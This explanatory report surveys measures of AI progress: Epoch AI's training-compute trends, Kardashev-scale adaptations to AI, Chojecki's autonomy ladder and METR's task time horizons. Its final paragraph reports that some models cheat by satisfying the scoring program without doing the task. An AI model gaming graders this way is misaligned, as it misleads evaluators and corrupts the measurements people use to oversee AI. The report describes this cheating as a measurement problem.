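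With data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable AI models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. For models among the ten largest at release, it grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period, but only 4.2-fold a year after about 2018. Epoch summarizes the trend as four- to fivefold growth a year, a doubling every five to six months. The slowdown may have happened because early researchers used far less hardware than was available, so they could scale up quickly until they needed large, purpose-built clusters, but Epoch isn't confident in this explanation.

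As a check, Epoch projected forward from GPT-3 at a growth rate of fourfold a year. This gave 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4 × 10²⁵ for December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra, which Epoch estimates at 5 × 10²⁵. The projections are close, but Epoch derived the growth rate partly from the same models it was trying to predict. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch gets 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest ones. Projecting both rates to March 2023 gives a range from about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 falls within that range, but after less than three years the top is already about nine times the bottom.

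The trend also depends on which techniques it includes. The computing power used for language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024, mostly because they started small and were catching up with the largest systems of other kinds. Since mid-2020, the computing power used for the ten largest language models has grown about fivefold a year.

Epoch's preferred estimate leaves out two versions of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because simulated games took up most of their training compute. Including them lowers growth since 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. But an Epoch table of models lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a tenth of what Google's translation system had used the year before, and at that size it would not be an outlier. Epoch has presumably revised its estimate for AlphaGo Zero or changed what it counts. Either would be a reason for caution about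 the trend, since two models can shift it so much.

### Dividing up the growth

Training compute is the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the length of the run. Chips are also idle part of the time, but that fraction seems to have changed little. Epoch AI estimated the trend in each of these three factors for the largest models since 2018. The shares in the table are on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. They don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

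| Quantity | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| All three multiplied | 3.65-fold | |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17-fold | |

The product is lower than the direct estimate because developers publish different details for different models. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares a Google system from 2016, trained on 800 GPUs, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024, trained on 16,384.

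Training compute grew 4.17-fold a year, partly because computation became cheaper and partly because companies spent more. Epoch AI uses a long-run gain in performance per dollar of 1.35-fold a year, so spending on a training run grew about threefold a year (4.17/1.35 = 3.09). Spending here means the price of the chips multiplied by the time they are in use. Longer runs account for a factor of 1.53. The rest is growth in the value of the chips in a training cluster, which doubled each year (a factor of 2.02), mainly because companies used more chips.

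At these rates, training compute grows about 1,260-fold over five years. Cheaper computation contributes a factor of 4.5 and higher spending a factor of 280. If computation per dollar instead grows 1.49-fold a year, as it did from 2023 to 2025, the factors are 7.3 and 172. So Moore's Law, even in the broad sense of computation per dollar, accounts for only 21% to 28% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

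Longer training runs may soon stop adding to the growth in AI computing power, as cleverness in circuit design stopped adding to the growth Moore described. A company that wants the best model by a certain date can start training earlier, but then it must use older chips and older methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year, the useful work done by a run of T years is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates yearly gains of 1.35-fold from hardware and 3-fold from better algorithms, or 4.05-fold combined. The rate g is then the natural logarithm of 4.05, about 1.4, and the best run length is about 8.6 months.

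Epoch expects training runs to reach this limit in length around May 2027, with a confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 4.17-fold to about 2.7-fold a year. Companies could make up the difference by buying chips faster.

### The case that Moore's Law drives AI progress

Growth in compute is only interesting if it leads to better AI. Epoch AI estimates that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade came from larger scale. Douglas and Verstyuk look at AI research as a whole, over five decades, using an economist's production function:

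Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is the output of AI research, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers, and A is their productivity. If K rises by 1%, Y rises by about α%.

They set α at 0.2 based on income shares rather than AI data. In a competitive market, α should equal the share of an industry's income that doesn't go to workers, which is about 20% in American scientific research companies. For K, they divided American investment in computers by the price of computation and allowed for old machines wearing out. For L, they counted computer scientists and systems analysts. Their measures of output are AI papers, AI patents, chess ratings, a language test, an image-recognition test, and their own index, which draws on 8,858 combinations of task and dataset.

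Papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing power doubled about every two. With an exponent (α) of 0.2 on computing power, each doubling of computing power raises output by 15%, so output takes five doublings, or ten years, to double. The full model roughly follows the historical data, even though Douglas and Verstyuk fitted only the height of each curve. Its fit isn't noticeably worse during the "AI winters", when funding for the field dried up.

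However, the five-to-one ratio assumes a constant number of researchers. If their number grew by 3% a year, output would double in about seven and a half years. Compute dominates the model only because it has grown so fast. Doubling the number of researchers would raise output by 74%, about five times as much as doubling computing power. Douglas and Verstyuk call labour the most underappreciated part of their result.

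The model is less accurate for tests of what AI can do. The index and the chess ratings doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than papers did. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI has been taking a growing share of all computing. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If computing power for AI doubled every six months, as training compute did over that period, then α = 0.2 would give a doubling of output every 2.5 years, close to the observed rates.

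But this revision weakens the case for Moore's Law, because Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute to higher spending. It also does little to explain the chess ratings, since the leading chess programs ran on ordinary processors and did not need Nvidia's chips.

The meaning of a doubling in these outputs is also unclear. The Elo scale is already logarithmic, so the doubling time for chess depends on Douglas and Verstyuk's decision to divide ratings by 400. Their index rises when researchers introduce new tests as well as when scores improve.

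The data are also limited, with 9 to 26 observations for each measure, and any two quantities that both rise steadily will seem to fit each other. The figures for computing and labour cover much more than AI, and α comes from a single year, 2017. Douglas and Verstyuk find support in the exponents of scaling laws, which relate the performance of one model to the compute used to train it. Those exponents are usually between 0.05 and 0.15, which is not very close to 0.2. With an exponent of 0.1, output would take 20 years to double instead of ten.

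### Money, results and small systems

Spending can't triple every year for long. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Leading developers can outgrow the industry for a while by using a larger share of its chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Once they can't increase their share any further, quadrupling their compute every year would require total spending to more than double every year. If spending started at 1% of world output and the economy didn't grow, seven doublings would take it above total world output.

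Moore made the same argument about his own industry in 1995. Chip sales had been 0.1% of world output in 1986, and if the trend continued, they would reach 10% by about 2025 and 100% by the middle of the century. He concluded that financial limits would increasingly determine the pace of technical progress.

The limit may still be some years away for the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's building plans that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The combined computing power of all AI chips sold has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so Anthropic's growth already depends on taking a larger share of that power.

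Equal amounts of compute can give different results. DeepMind trained its language model Chinchilla with slightly less compute than its predecessor Gopher (5.8 × 10²³ FLOP compared with 6.3 × 10²³, according to Epoch AI's table). But Chinchilla did better on most tests because it was a smaller network trained on much more text.

Epoch AI's trend for the largest models covers only the top ten by training compute, so a system that needs little compute can't affect it, however good it is. Poker programs, for example, improved while their training compute fell. Epoch AI lists 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for Libratus, which beat professionals at two-player poker in 2017, and 6.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about an 8,000th as much, for Pluribus, which beat them at the harder six-player game in 2019. Neither figure includes the searching that both programs do during play.

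Three months after Pluribus, DeepMind published AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II and took 1.7 million times as much compute to train. A chart of training compute would show AlphaStar setting a record and Pluribus level with a 2011 program that recognized handwritten digits. The older versions of Stockfish, which used no training compute, wouldn't appear on it.

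## The Kardashev scale and its adaptations to AI

Training compute is one input to AI. The Kardashev scale measures a more general one, the total power a civilization uses. Astronomers devised the scale to think about life on other planets, and a few writers have recently adapted it to AI.

### What Kardashev was estimating

In 1964 the Soviet astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev wanted to know whether radio telescopes could pick up signals from other civilizations. That depended on how powerful a transmitter they could run, so he began with how much power they might have. He described three types:

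- Type I is close to the technological level of Earth. Kardashev put its power use at 4 × 10¹² watts, his estimate for humanity at the time.
- Type II harnesses all the energy its star radiates, for example with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the star. For the Sun this is 4 × 10²⁶ watts.
- Type III commands energy on the scale of its galaxy, 4 × 10³⁷ watts, or the output of 100 billion Suns.

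Kardashev then converted power into information by dividing the power reaching a receiver by the energy required for one bit to stand out from the radio noise (Gurses, 2026, *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*). Only the power part of his calculation became famous, but two of the adaptations to AI restore something like the energy per bit.

Kardashev's types are unevenly spaced, with a factor of 10¹⁴ between Types I and II and 10¹¹ between Types II and III. In 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan proposed even steps with decimals in between, so that Type 1.0 is 10¹⁶ watts, Type 1.1 is 10¹⁷ watts, and so on. As a formula, with P in watts, this is

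K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

A power use of one megawatt corresponds to K = 0 on the Kardashev scale, and each tenfold increase in power adds 0.1. Types I, II and III correspond to 10¹⁶, 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ watts.

Humanity was at Type I in 1964 by Kardashev's own definition, and it now uses nearly five times as much power. Under Sagan's definition, it would need about 500 times its present power to reach Type I. A third definition, which became popular later, sets Type I at the amount of sunlight that reaches a planet. *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (Ćirković, 2016) puts this at 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts for Earth, or K = 1.12. The highest threshold is more than 40,000 times the lowest, so a claim that humanity is approaching Type I is unclear unless it states the threshold in watts.

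### Where humanity and its data centres stand

The world's energy supply in 2025 was 600.3 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), an average of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, from which Gurses calculates K = 0.73 for humanity. Data centres used 1.75 exajoules of electricity, an average of 55 gigawatts, which gives K = 0.47. Generating and delivering that electricity took about 2.3 times as much primary energy (energy in fuel and other sources before conversion), or about 130 gigawatts, which gives K = 0.51.

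The Kardashev scale is logarithmic, so differences between values of K are meaningful but ratios are not. Data centres score 0.51 and humanity scores 0.73, yet data centres use only 0.7% of humanity's energy. Gurses estimates K = 0.49 for humanity in the year 1 CE, including food for people and feed for animals. By that estimate, data centres now use about one and a half times as much power as all of humanity did then.

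Even people who work with the Kardashev scale have misread it because it is logarithmic. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) describes humanity as roughly three-quarters of the way from a pre-industrial baseline at K = 0 to the full energy budget of a planet. In watts, humanity is about 0.2% of the way to Type I. K = 0 is also too low for a pre-industrial baseline, since it is only one megawatt and humanity was at an estimated K of about 0.40 in 3200 BCE.

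### The case for measuring energy

In a 2026 filing, SpaceX used the Kardashev scale to describe its plans for AI, calling orbital data centres a first step towards a Type II civilization.

A civilization can't get far past Type I while it does everything on its home planet, so anyone who expects energy use to keep growing has reason to look beyond Earth. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Almost all the power people use also ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. Gurses calculates that a radiator as large as the Earth's surface, at the Earth's distance from the Sun, would be at 260 kelvin for a power use of 10¹⁶ watts, with sunlight still supplying most of the heat. At 10¹⁹ watts, or K = 1.3, it would be at 769 kelvin, about 500 °C.

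Ćirković argues more generally that there are so many possible technologies that anyone searching for other civilizations needs a crude way to sort them. Power use works as a measure for any civilization, whatever its biology or machinery, and it can be detected from far away. A civilization that captured its star's light would have to release the energy as infrared radiation, which telescopes can look for.

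A civilization that runs N computing devices, each doing f operations per second at ε joules per operation, uses N × f × ε watts, which can't exceed the power it has. If physics sets a minimum for ε, the civilization's total power limits how many operations it can perform per second, regardless of how the devices are designed.

### What K registers and what it misses

Doubling a civilization's power use adds 0.1 × log₁₀ 2, or about 0.03, to its K. For humanity, this would mean doubling the output of every power station, oil well and coal mine. Another 100 gigawatts of AI data centres, nearly twice the average draw of all data centres in 2025, would add about 0.0002, or 0.0005 if we count the primary energy used to generate the electricity. Switching off every data centre in the world would lower K by about 0.0003, also counted in primary energy.

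These changes are smaller than the differences between energy statistics. Sharma uses 620 exajoules for 2024, while the 2025 figure above, from a different organisation, is 600.3 exajoules. That difference changes K by 0.0014, six times the effect of 100 gigawatts of new data centres.

The Kardashev rating, K, is based on how much power a civilisation uses, so it would fall slightly if data centres did the same work with a hundredth of the power. More efficient AI can raise K only if cheaper computing leads people to use more energy in total.

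K is based on power use, so it doesn't reflect the large gains in computing efficiency. Between 1950 and 2025, humanity's power use grew about sixfold, raising its K from 0.65 to 0.73. Over the same period, Gurses calculates, the energy per operation fell by a factor of about five trillion between ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and El Capitan, a current supercomputer.

K is better suited to judging how far humanity is from a Type II civilization. Sharma discusses Terafab, a venture of Tesla, SpaceX and xAI that aims to produce more than a terawatt (10¹² watts) of AI computing capacity each year. As of May 2026, it had only been announced. If it added one terawatt a year for a century and nothing wore out, humanity's K would reach about 0.81. At that pace, reaching Type II would take 100 trillion years.

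Exponential growth would be much faster. Humanity's power use has grown by about 2.4% a year since 1950, and at that rate it would reach Type I in about 260 years and Type II in about 1,200. Extrapolating 75 years of data over 1,200 years gives a very poor forecast, but it shows that SpaceX's claim depends on centuries of compound growth, to which the first orbital data centres would contribute almost nothing.

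### Is bigger better?

Critics of the scale often say it assumes that bigger is better. One of them, Kecskes, proposed ranking civilizations by transport, communications and materials as well as energy. Another, Galántai, proposed ranking them by how large a catastrophe they could survive. Ćirković agrees with Kecskes's motive but considers the scheme too complicated to catch on. Astronomers would struggle to apply Galántai's ranking because robustness is hard to observe from a distance. A civilization also becomes more robust mainly by spreading out and using more resources, which Kardashev's scale already measures.

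The astrophysicist John Barrow instead ranked civilizations by the smallest things they can manipulate. His scale runs from objects about our own size, through genes, molecules and atoms, to elementary particles and finally the structure of space and time. Barrow's scale fits the history of computing better than K does, because engineers improved computers largely by making transistors smaller.

The strongest objection to applying the scale to AI is that a system's power use may not reflect its complexity. Ćirković points out that a small structure may be more complex than a large one. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which gives it a K of −0.47, while an AI server that draws 10.2 kilowatts gets −0.20. K does not measure how well either of them reasons. It also does not account for temperature, although a colder computer can in principle process more bits with the same energy. Partly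 for that reason, Ćirković and Robert Bradbury once argued that "we should either entirely abandon or significantly modify" the classification.

In his later review, Ćirković nevertheless defends the Kardashev scale. Kardashev offered a rule of thumb for planning searches for extraterrestrial civilizations, called his own estimates tentative, and had no theory of what intelligence is. The scale describes the limit that power sets on what a civilization can achieve within the known laws of physics, and was never meant to rank methods.

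This is a good defence of Kardashev, but it doesn't make K useful for tracking AI. A ceiling is little help in measuring things far below it, and data centres use less than a hundredth of the energy humanity already has. Applying the ceiling to AI requires working out how much computing it allows.

### Power, share and operations per joule

Sharma's scale does this with a single multiplication:

C = f × P × η

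Here P is a civilization's total power, f is the share it spends on computing, η is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) its hardware does per joule, and C is the result in FLOP per second. With η at 10¹², all of humanity's power would support 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP per second, while 1% of a Type I civilization's power would support 10²⁶. To make such numbers easier to picture, Sharma divides them by 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a rough estimate for one human brain. Using 1% of a Type I civilization's power would then support ten billion "brain-equivalents", about one for each person.

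Unlike K, this product includes efficiency. A hundredfold improvement in η raises the product as much as a hundredfold increase in power, and spending 10% of the energy on computing instead of 1% raises it another tenfold. Sharma concludes that energy doesn't currently limit machine computation, since humanity could support far more of it with the power it already has.

World energy use and population are well known, but the efficiency of 10¹² operations per joule is more of a judgement. El Capitan does 5.9 × 10¹⁰ with 64-bit numbers. The specifications of Nvidia's B200 chip imply about 4 × 10¹² with 16-bit numbers and 4 × 10¹³ with 4-bit ones, before losses from moving data, cooling and idle time. Sharma also has to guess what fraction of data-centre computing is AI, and uses 5% to 30% for 2024. The brain's speed is the most disputed input, with estimates from 10¹⁵ to at least 10¹⁷ operations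 per second, depending on which events count as operations.

Together these make the number of brain-equivalents uncertain by 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude in either direction, so the top of the range is at least 1,000 times the bottom. Sharma's midpoint estimate for 2024 is about a million brain-equivalents of AI computing, which is inconsistent with the "tens of millions" Sharma later presents as a robust conclusion. Comparisons between civilizations are more reliable, because an error in the estimate of the brain's speed changes both counts by the same factor.

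Even today's value of f depends on what is counted. Sharma gives 0.24% for 2024 by dividing the electricity that data centres use by the world's primary energy. The 2025 figure of 0.7% quoted earlier is higher mainly because it counts the fuel used to generate the electricity.

The formula is most useful for checking whether a forecast is physically possible. Sharma starts from a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. At tenfold growth a year, the largest run in 2035 would need a billion times as much compute. If the energy for a run grew 1,000-fold, efficiency would have to improve a millionfold, to 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule. Because one FLOP involves many operations on single bits, this efficiency would be close to the physical limit for ordinary computers at room temperature.

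If training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, close to the recent trend, the 2035 run would need about 400,000 times as much compute as the 2026 run. With 1,000 times the energy, efficiency would have to improve 400-fold. Sharma considers energy growth of 100- to 1,000-fold plausible, but the upper figure seems generous. The 2026 run would use about 83 gigawatt-hours, so with 1,000-fold growth a single training run would use a fifth of the electricity that all the world's data centres used in 2024.

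The scale doesn't distinguish between AI techniques, because η depends on the chip and the number format. A language model that answers immediately, the same model reasoning at length, and a tiny puzzle network all have roughly the same η on the same GPU. An algorithm that needs half the calculation for the same answer leaves C unchanged, but switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers raises η tenfold on the B200's specifications, even if the answers are worse. The hand-coded versions of Stockfish score close to zero because they work mostly with whole numbers.

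### The least energy an operation can take

The Landauer limit is the physical constraint on these forecasts. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

A box containing a single gas molecule shows where the formula comes from. The box stays at temperature T and has a partition down the middle. The bit is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means ensuring the molecule ends up in the left half, wherever it started.

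To do this, remove the partition, so that the molecule can move through the whole volume V. Then push a piston in slowly from the right until only the left half remains. One molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v, so the work needed to halve the volume is

W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2

The molecule's average energy depends only on the temperature, which hasn't changed. All the work must therefore have left the box as heat.

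The limit is the same whether the bit is a transistor, a magnet or a molecule, because it follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Erasing a random bit reduces its possible values from two to one, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2, and the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy. Releasing heat Q into surroundings at temperature T adds Q/T to their entropy, so Q must be at least kT ln 2. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

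Gurses cites an experiment in which Bérut and colleagues moved a microscopic bead between two positions. The more slowly they moved it, the closer their energy use came to the limit. Fast, reliable switches need more energy. A switch that could run for about the age of the universe without a thermal error needs an energy barrier of roughly 100 times the limit, although it could in principle recover part of that energy.

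The limit applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed that a computer can avoid the limit by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. Ordinary chips don't do this, because their logic gates constantly overwrite old values.

### Adding efficiency to K

Gurses uses the Landauer limit as the zero point of an efficiency index, B, that can be added to K. If ε is the energy a civilization spends on one operation, then

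B = (1/10) × log₁₀(ε₀/ε)

where ε₀ is the Landauer limit at 2.725 kelvin, or 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. That is the temperature of the microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and no civilization can at present radiate heat into colder surroundings. The sum K + B is the capability index, Ξ. Each tenfold gain in efficiency adds 0.1, the same as a tenfold gain in power.

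A logic gate on a modern chip uses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules of primary energy each time it switches. This is 10^7.8 times ε₀, so B is −0.78, and humanity's Ξ is 0.73 − 0.78 = −0.05. About 0.20 of the shortfall in B comes from computers releasing heat at room temperature instead of at 2.7 kelvin. The other 0.57 comes from the chips and their electricity supply, which together use about 500,000 times the Landauer limit at room temperature.

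This index makes the defence of K as a ceiling exact. For operations that erase random bits and radiate the heat into space, B can't rise above zero, so Ξ can't exceed K. In principle, humanity could do about 60 million times as many such operations with its present power. A factor of 110 of that improvement would require vast radiators barely warmer than empty space. The rest would come from improving the chips and their electricity supply, and would add 0.57 to Ξ, twice the 0.27 that humanity would gain by reaching Type I with today's chips. From 1950 to 2025, Ξ for computing rose by 1.35, and growth in K contributed only 6% of that.

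The index can also rate single machines, but it combines their size and efficiency. An Nvidia DGX H200 server is slightly more efficient than El Capitan, with a B of −0.98 compared with −1.04. But El Capitan has the higher Ξ (−0.85 compared with −1.15) because it draws about 3,000 times as much power. The highest value Gurses found for an existing machine is −0.81, for a cluster of 9,216 Google Ironwood AI chips.

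This scale is firmer than the one based on brain-equivalents because power and energy per operation can both be measured. Still, published figures for the energy of one switching event range from 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, which moves B between −0.64 and −0.84. The choice of what to count as an operation matters more. Counting each bit of El Capitan's results instead of each gate switch lowers humanity's Ξ from −0.05 to −0.31.

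Ξ can distinguish between some kinds of hardware, but not between the methods that run on them. It doesn't account for unnecessary work that a system avoids. For example, a spiking chip that skips three-quarters of its multiplications keeps the same B if each remaining operation uses the same energy.

Quantum computers are harder to score. Their logic steps are reversible, so Gurses counts only the resets that correct errors. By this count, a projected machine drawing about 125 megawatts would use about 20 billion times as much energy per operation as an ordinary gate, which gives it a B of −1.80. Yet it could factor a 2,048-bit number in eight hours, which is far beyond any known method on ordinary computers. It scores very poorly because the formula doesn't include the problem it solves. Gurses accepts this limitation and notes that a random pattern and a working machine count equally if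 they contain the same number of specified bits.

The table shows how the three energy-based measures respond to different kinds of progress, with everything else held fixed.

| Change | K | Sharma's C | Gurses's Ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the power | +0.03 | Doubles | +0.03 |
| 100 times as many operations per joule | No change | 100 times higher | +0.20 |
| The same result from a hundredth of the operations | No change | No change | No change |

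### A ladder without energy

The third adaptation keeps Kardashev's idea of ranked levels but does not base them on energy use. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) defines levels from AAI-0, for fixed scripts, through AAI-1, for language-model agents, to AAI-4, for systems that match human professionals at every kind of task tested. A further level, AAI-5, is for superintelligence.

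A system gets scores from 0 to 1 on ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination, physical action, accuracy about the world, and economic throughput. The overall index is a weighted geometric mean,

Index = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W)

where each x is a score, each w is its weight, and W is the sum of the weights. A geometric mean penalizes uneven systems. With two equally weighted axes, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5, while 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.3. An ordinary average would be 0.5 in both cases.

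Chojecki adds a self-improvement coefficient, κ, which is the gain in the index per unit of resources the system spends on its own initiative. If the index rises from 0.50 to 0.52 while an agent spends $1,000 improving itself, κ is 0.00002 per dollar. Dividing by resources instead of time prevents a developer from raising κ just by spending faster. It also requires a common unit for chip time, fees for online services and human operators' time.

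The self-revision axis has a more careful test of whether a system improved itself. In one example, an agent rewrites its search index and its accuracy rises from 0.78 to 0.84, while a frozen copy rises to 0.80 on the same tests. The agent gets credit for the 0.04 difference, but only if the gain disappears when evaluators undo the change. This safeguard would strengthen many claims about self-improving AI.

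The index has a serious flaw because a zero on any axis makes the whole product zero. Systems at AAI-0 and AAI-1 score zero for self-revision by definition, so a fixed script and a capable language-model agent tie at zero. Chojecki's illustration, which uses invented scores, doesn't follow the formula. It gives the script 0.13 and the agent 0.40, although both have a zero for self-revision. The agent's 0.40 matches the ordinary average of its scores.

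The scale is also almost entirely untested, as Chojecki evaluates no real systems and leaves the test tasks to future work. The weights, such as 1.5 for self-revision and 0.5 for physical action, and the thresholds for each level are Chojecki's choices. Each axis also needs a lower and an upper reference point. The suggested lower point is usually a well-tuned language-model agent, so such an agent would score zero on those axes however capable it was.

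Chojecki also proves a theorem that an AAI-3 system, which the paper calls "baby AGI", will reach superintelligence in finite time under certain conditions. These include that every axis keeps improving at some minimum rate until it passes the required threshold, and that the rate of self-improvement keeps rising towards its maximum. Sceptics of rapid self-improvement doubt these assumptions, so the proof does not answer their objections.

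The ten separate scores could still help to compare techniques. For example, a language-model agent might do well on tool use and poorly on memory, while a chess program would score near zero for generality. Economic throughput is the number of tasks completed per dollar at a required quality, so it would rise if a better algorithm did the same tasks more cheaply, an improvement that K, C and Ξ do not measure. However, the score is capped at 1, so once a system reached the upper reference point, further cost reductions would not raise it.

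## Growth curves fitted to the length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a research non-profit, rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, regardless of how long the AI takes. A system with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take people an hour. The horizon has no maximum, but to measure it METR needs tasks long enough that the best systems fail at them, and these are increasingly hard to find.

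METR published its first chart of horizons against release dates in March 2025. The chart shows exponential growth and has become one of the most widely cited pieces of evidence on how fast AI is improving.

### From timed attempts to a trend line

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the procedure in detail in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They analyse a version of METR's test suite with 228 tasks, mostly in software, which range from looking up a fact to training a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories). Each task comes with written instructions and a program that checks whether an answer passes.

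METR recruits software engineers, usually about four per task, and times their attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes after one hour and four hours would give a length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few successes or no valid times, so it used an expert's figure instead.

AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each system's passes and failures:

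ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success on a task of length t, so p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. A more capable system has a higher α, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). The equation describes a logistic curve, but it relates success to task length and isn't a growth curve.

The success rate of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 declines much more gradually with task length than the word "horizon" suggests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 0.41, so the odds of success fall by a third each time a task doubles in length. On the same curve, the model would complete 63% of two-hour tasks and 30% of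 20-hour tasks.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, using only models that were at or near the frontier when they came out. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't build in the exponential trend.

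### How fast the horizon has doubled

METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled every seven months since 2019. In its January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. The estimated doubling time since 2019 barely changed, but the doubling time since 2024 was less than half that.

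The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and presented METR's evaluations of abilities that matter for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. Citing the news site The Information, it also says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

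| Suite | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, March 2025 | Since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Recent models | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

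The starting year affects the fitted growth rate more than the choice of suite does. At the fastest rate in the table, horizons would grow from 12 hours to a working month (167 hours) in 11 months, while at a doubling time of 196 days this would take two years. The November estimate shows slower growth than January's 89-day doubling time, but the two come from different tasks and probably different periods, so the difference is not good evidence of a slowdown.

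METR's first trend line can now be tested fairly against later models, and its forecast was much too low after less than two years. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. Doubling every seven months from there would have given 2 hours 40 minutes by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR's estimate for that model was 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval was five hours. By September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out, the projection would have reached only 5 hours 20 minutes.

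### How firm the horizons are

METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little data to set an upper limit. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

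Errors in measuring how long tasks take people also affect the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, accounted for the uncertainty in estimating a task's length from a few attempts by a few people, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who struggled for hours and gave up. Accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's engineers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as people usually differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

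The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the line moves up or down but keeps its slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or five months of progress at one doubling every four months. The slope would change only if the error grew with task length, for example if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest engineers. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

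The way cheating was counted made a much larger difference. Some models try to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating runs counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

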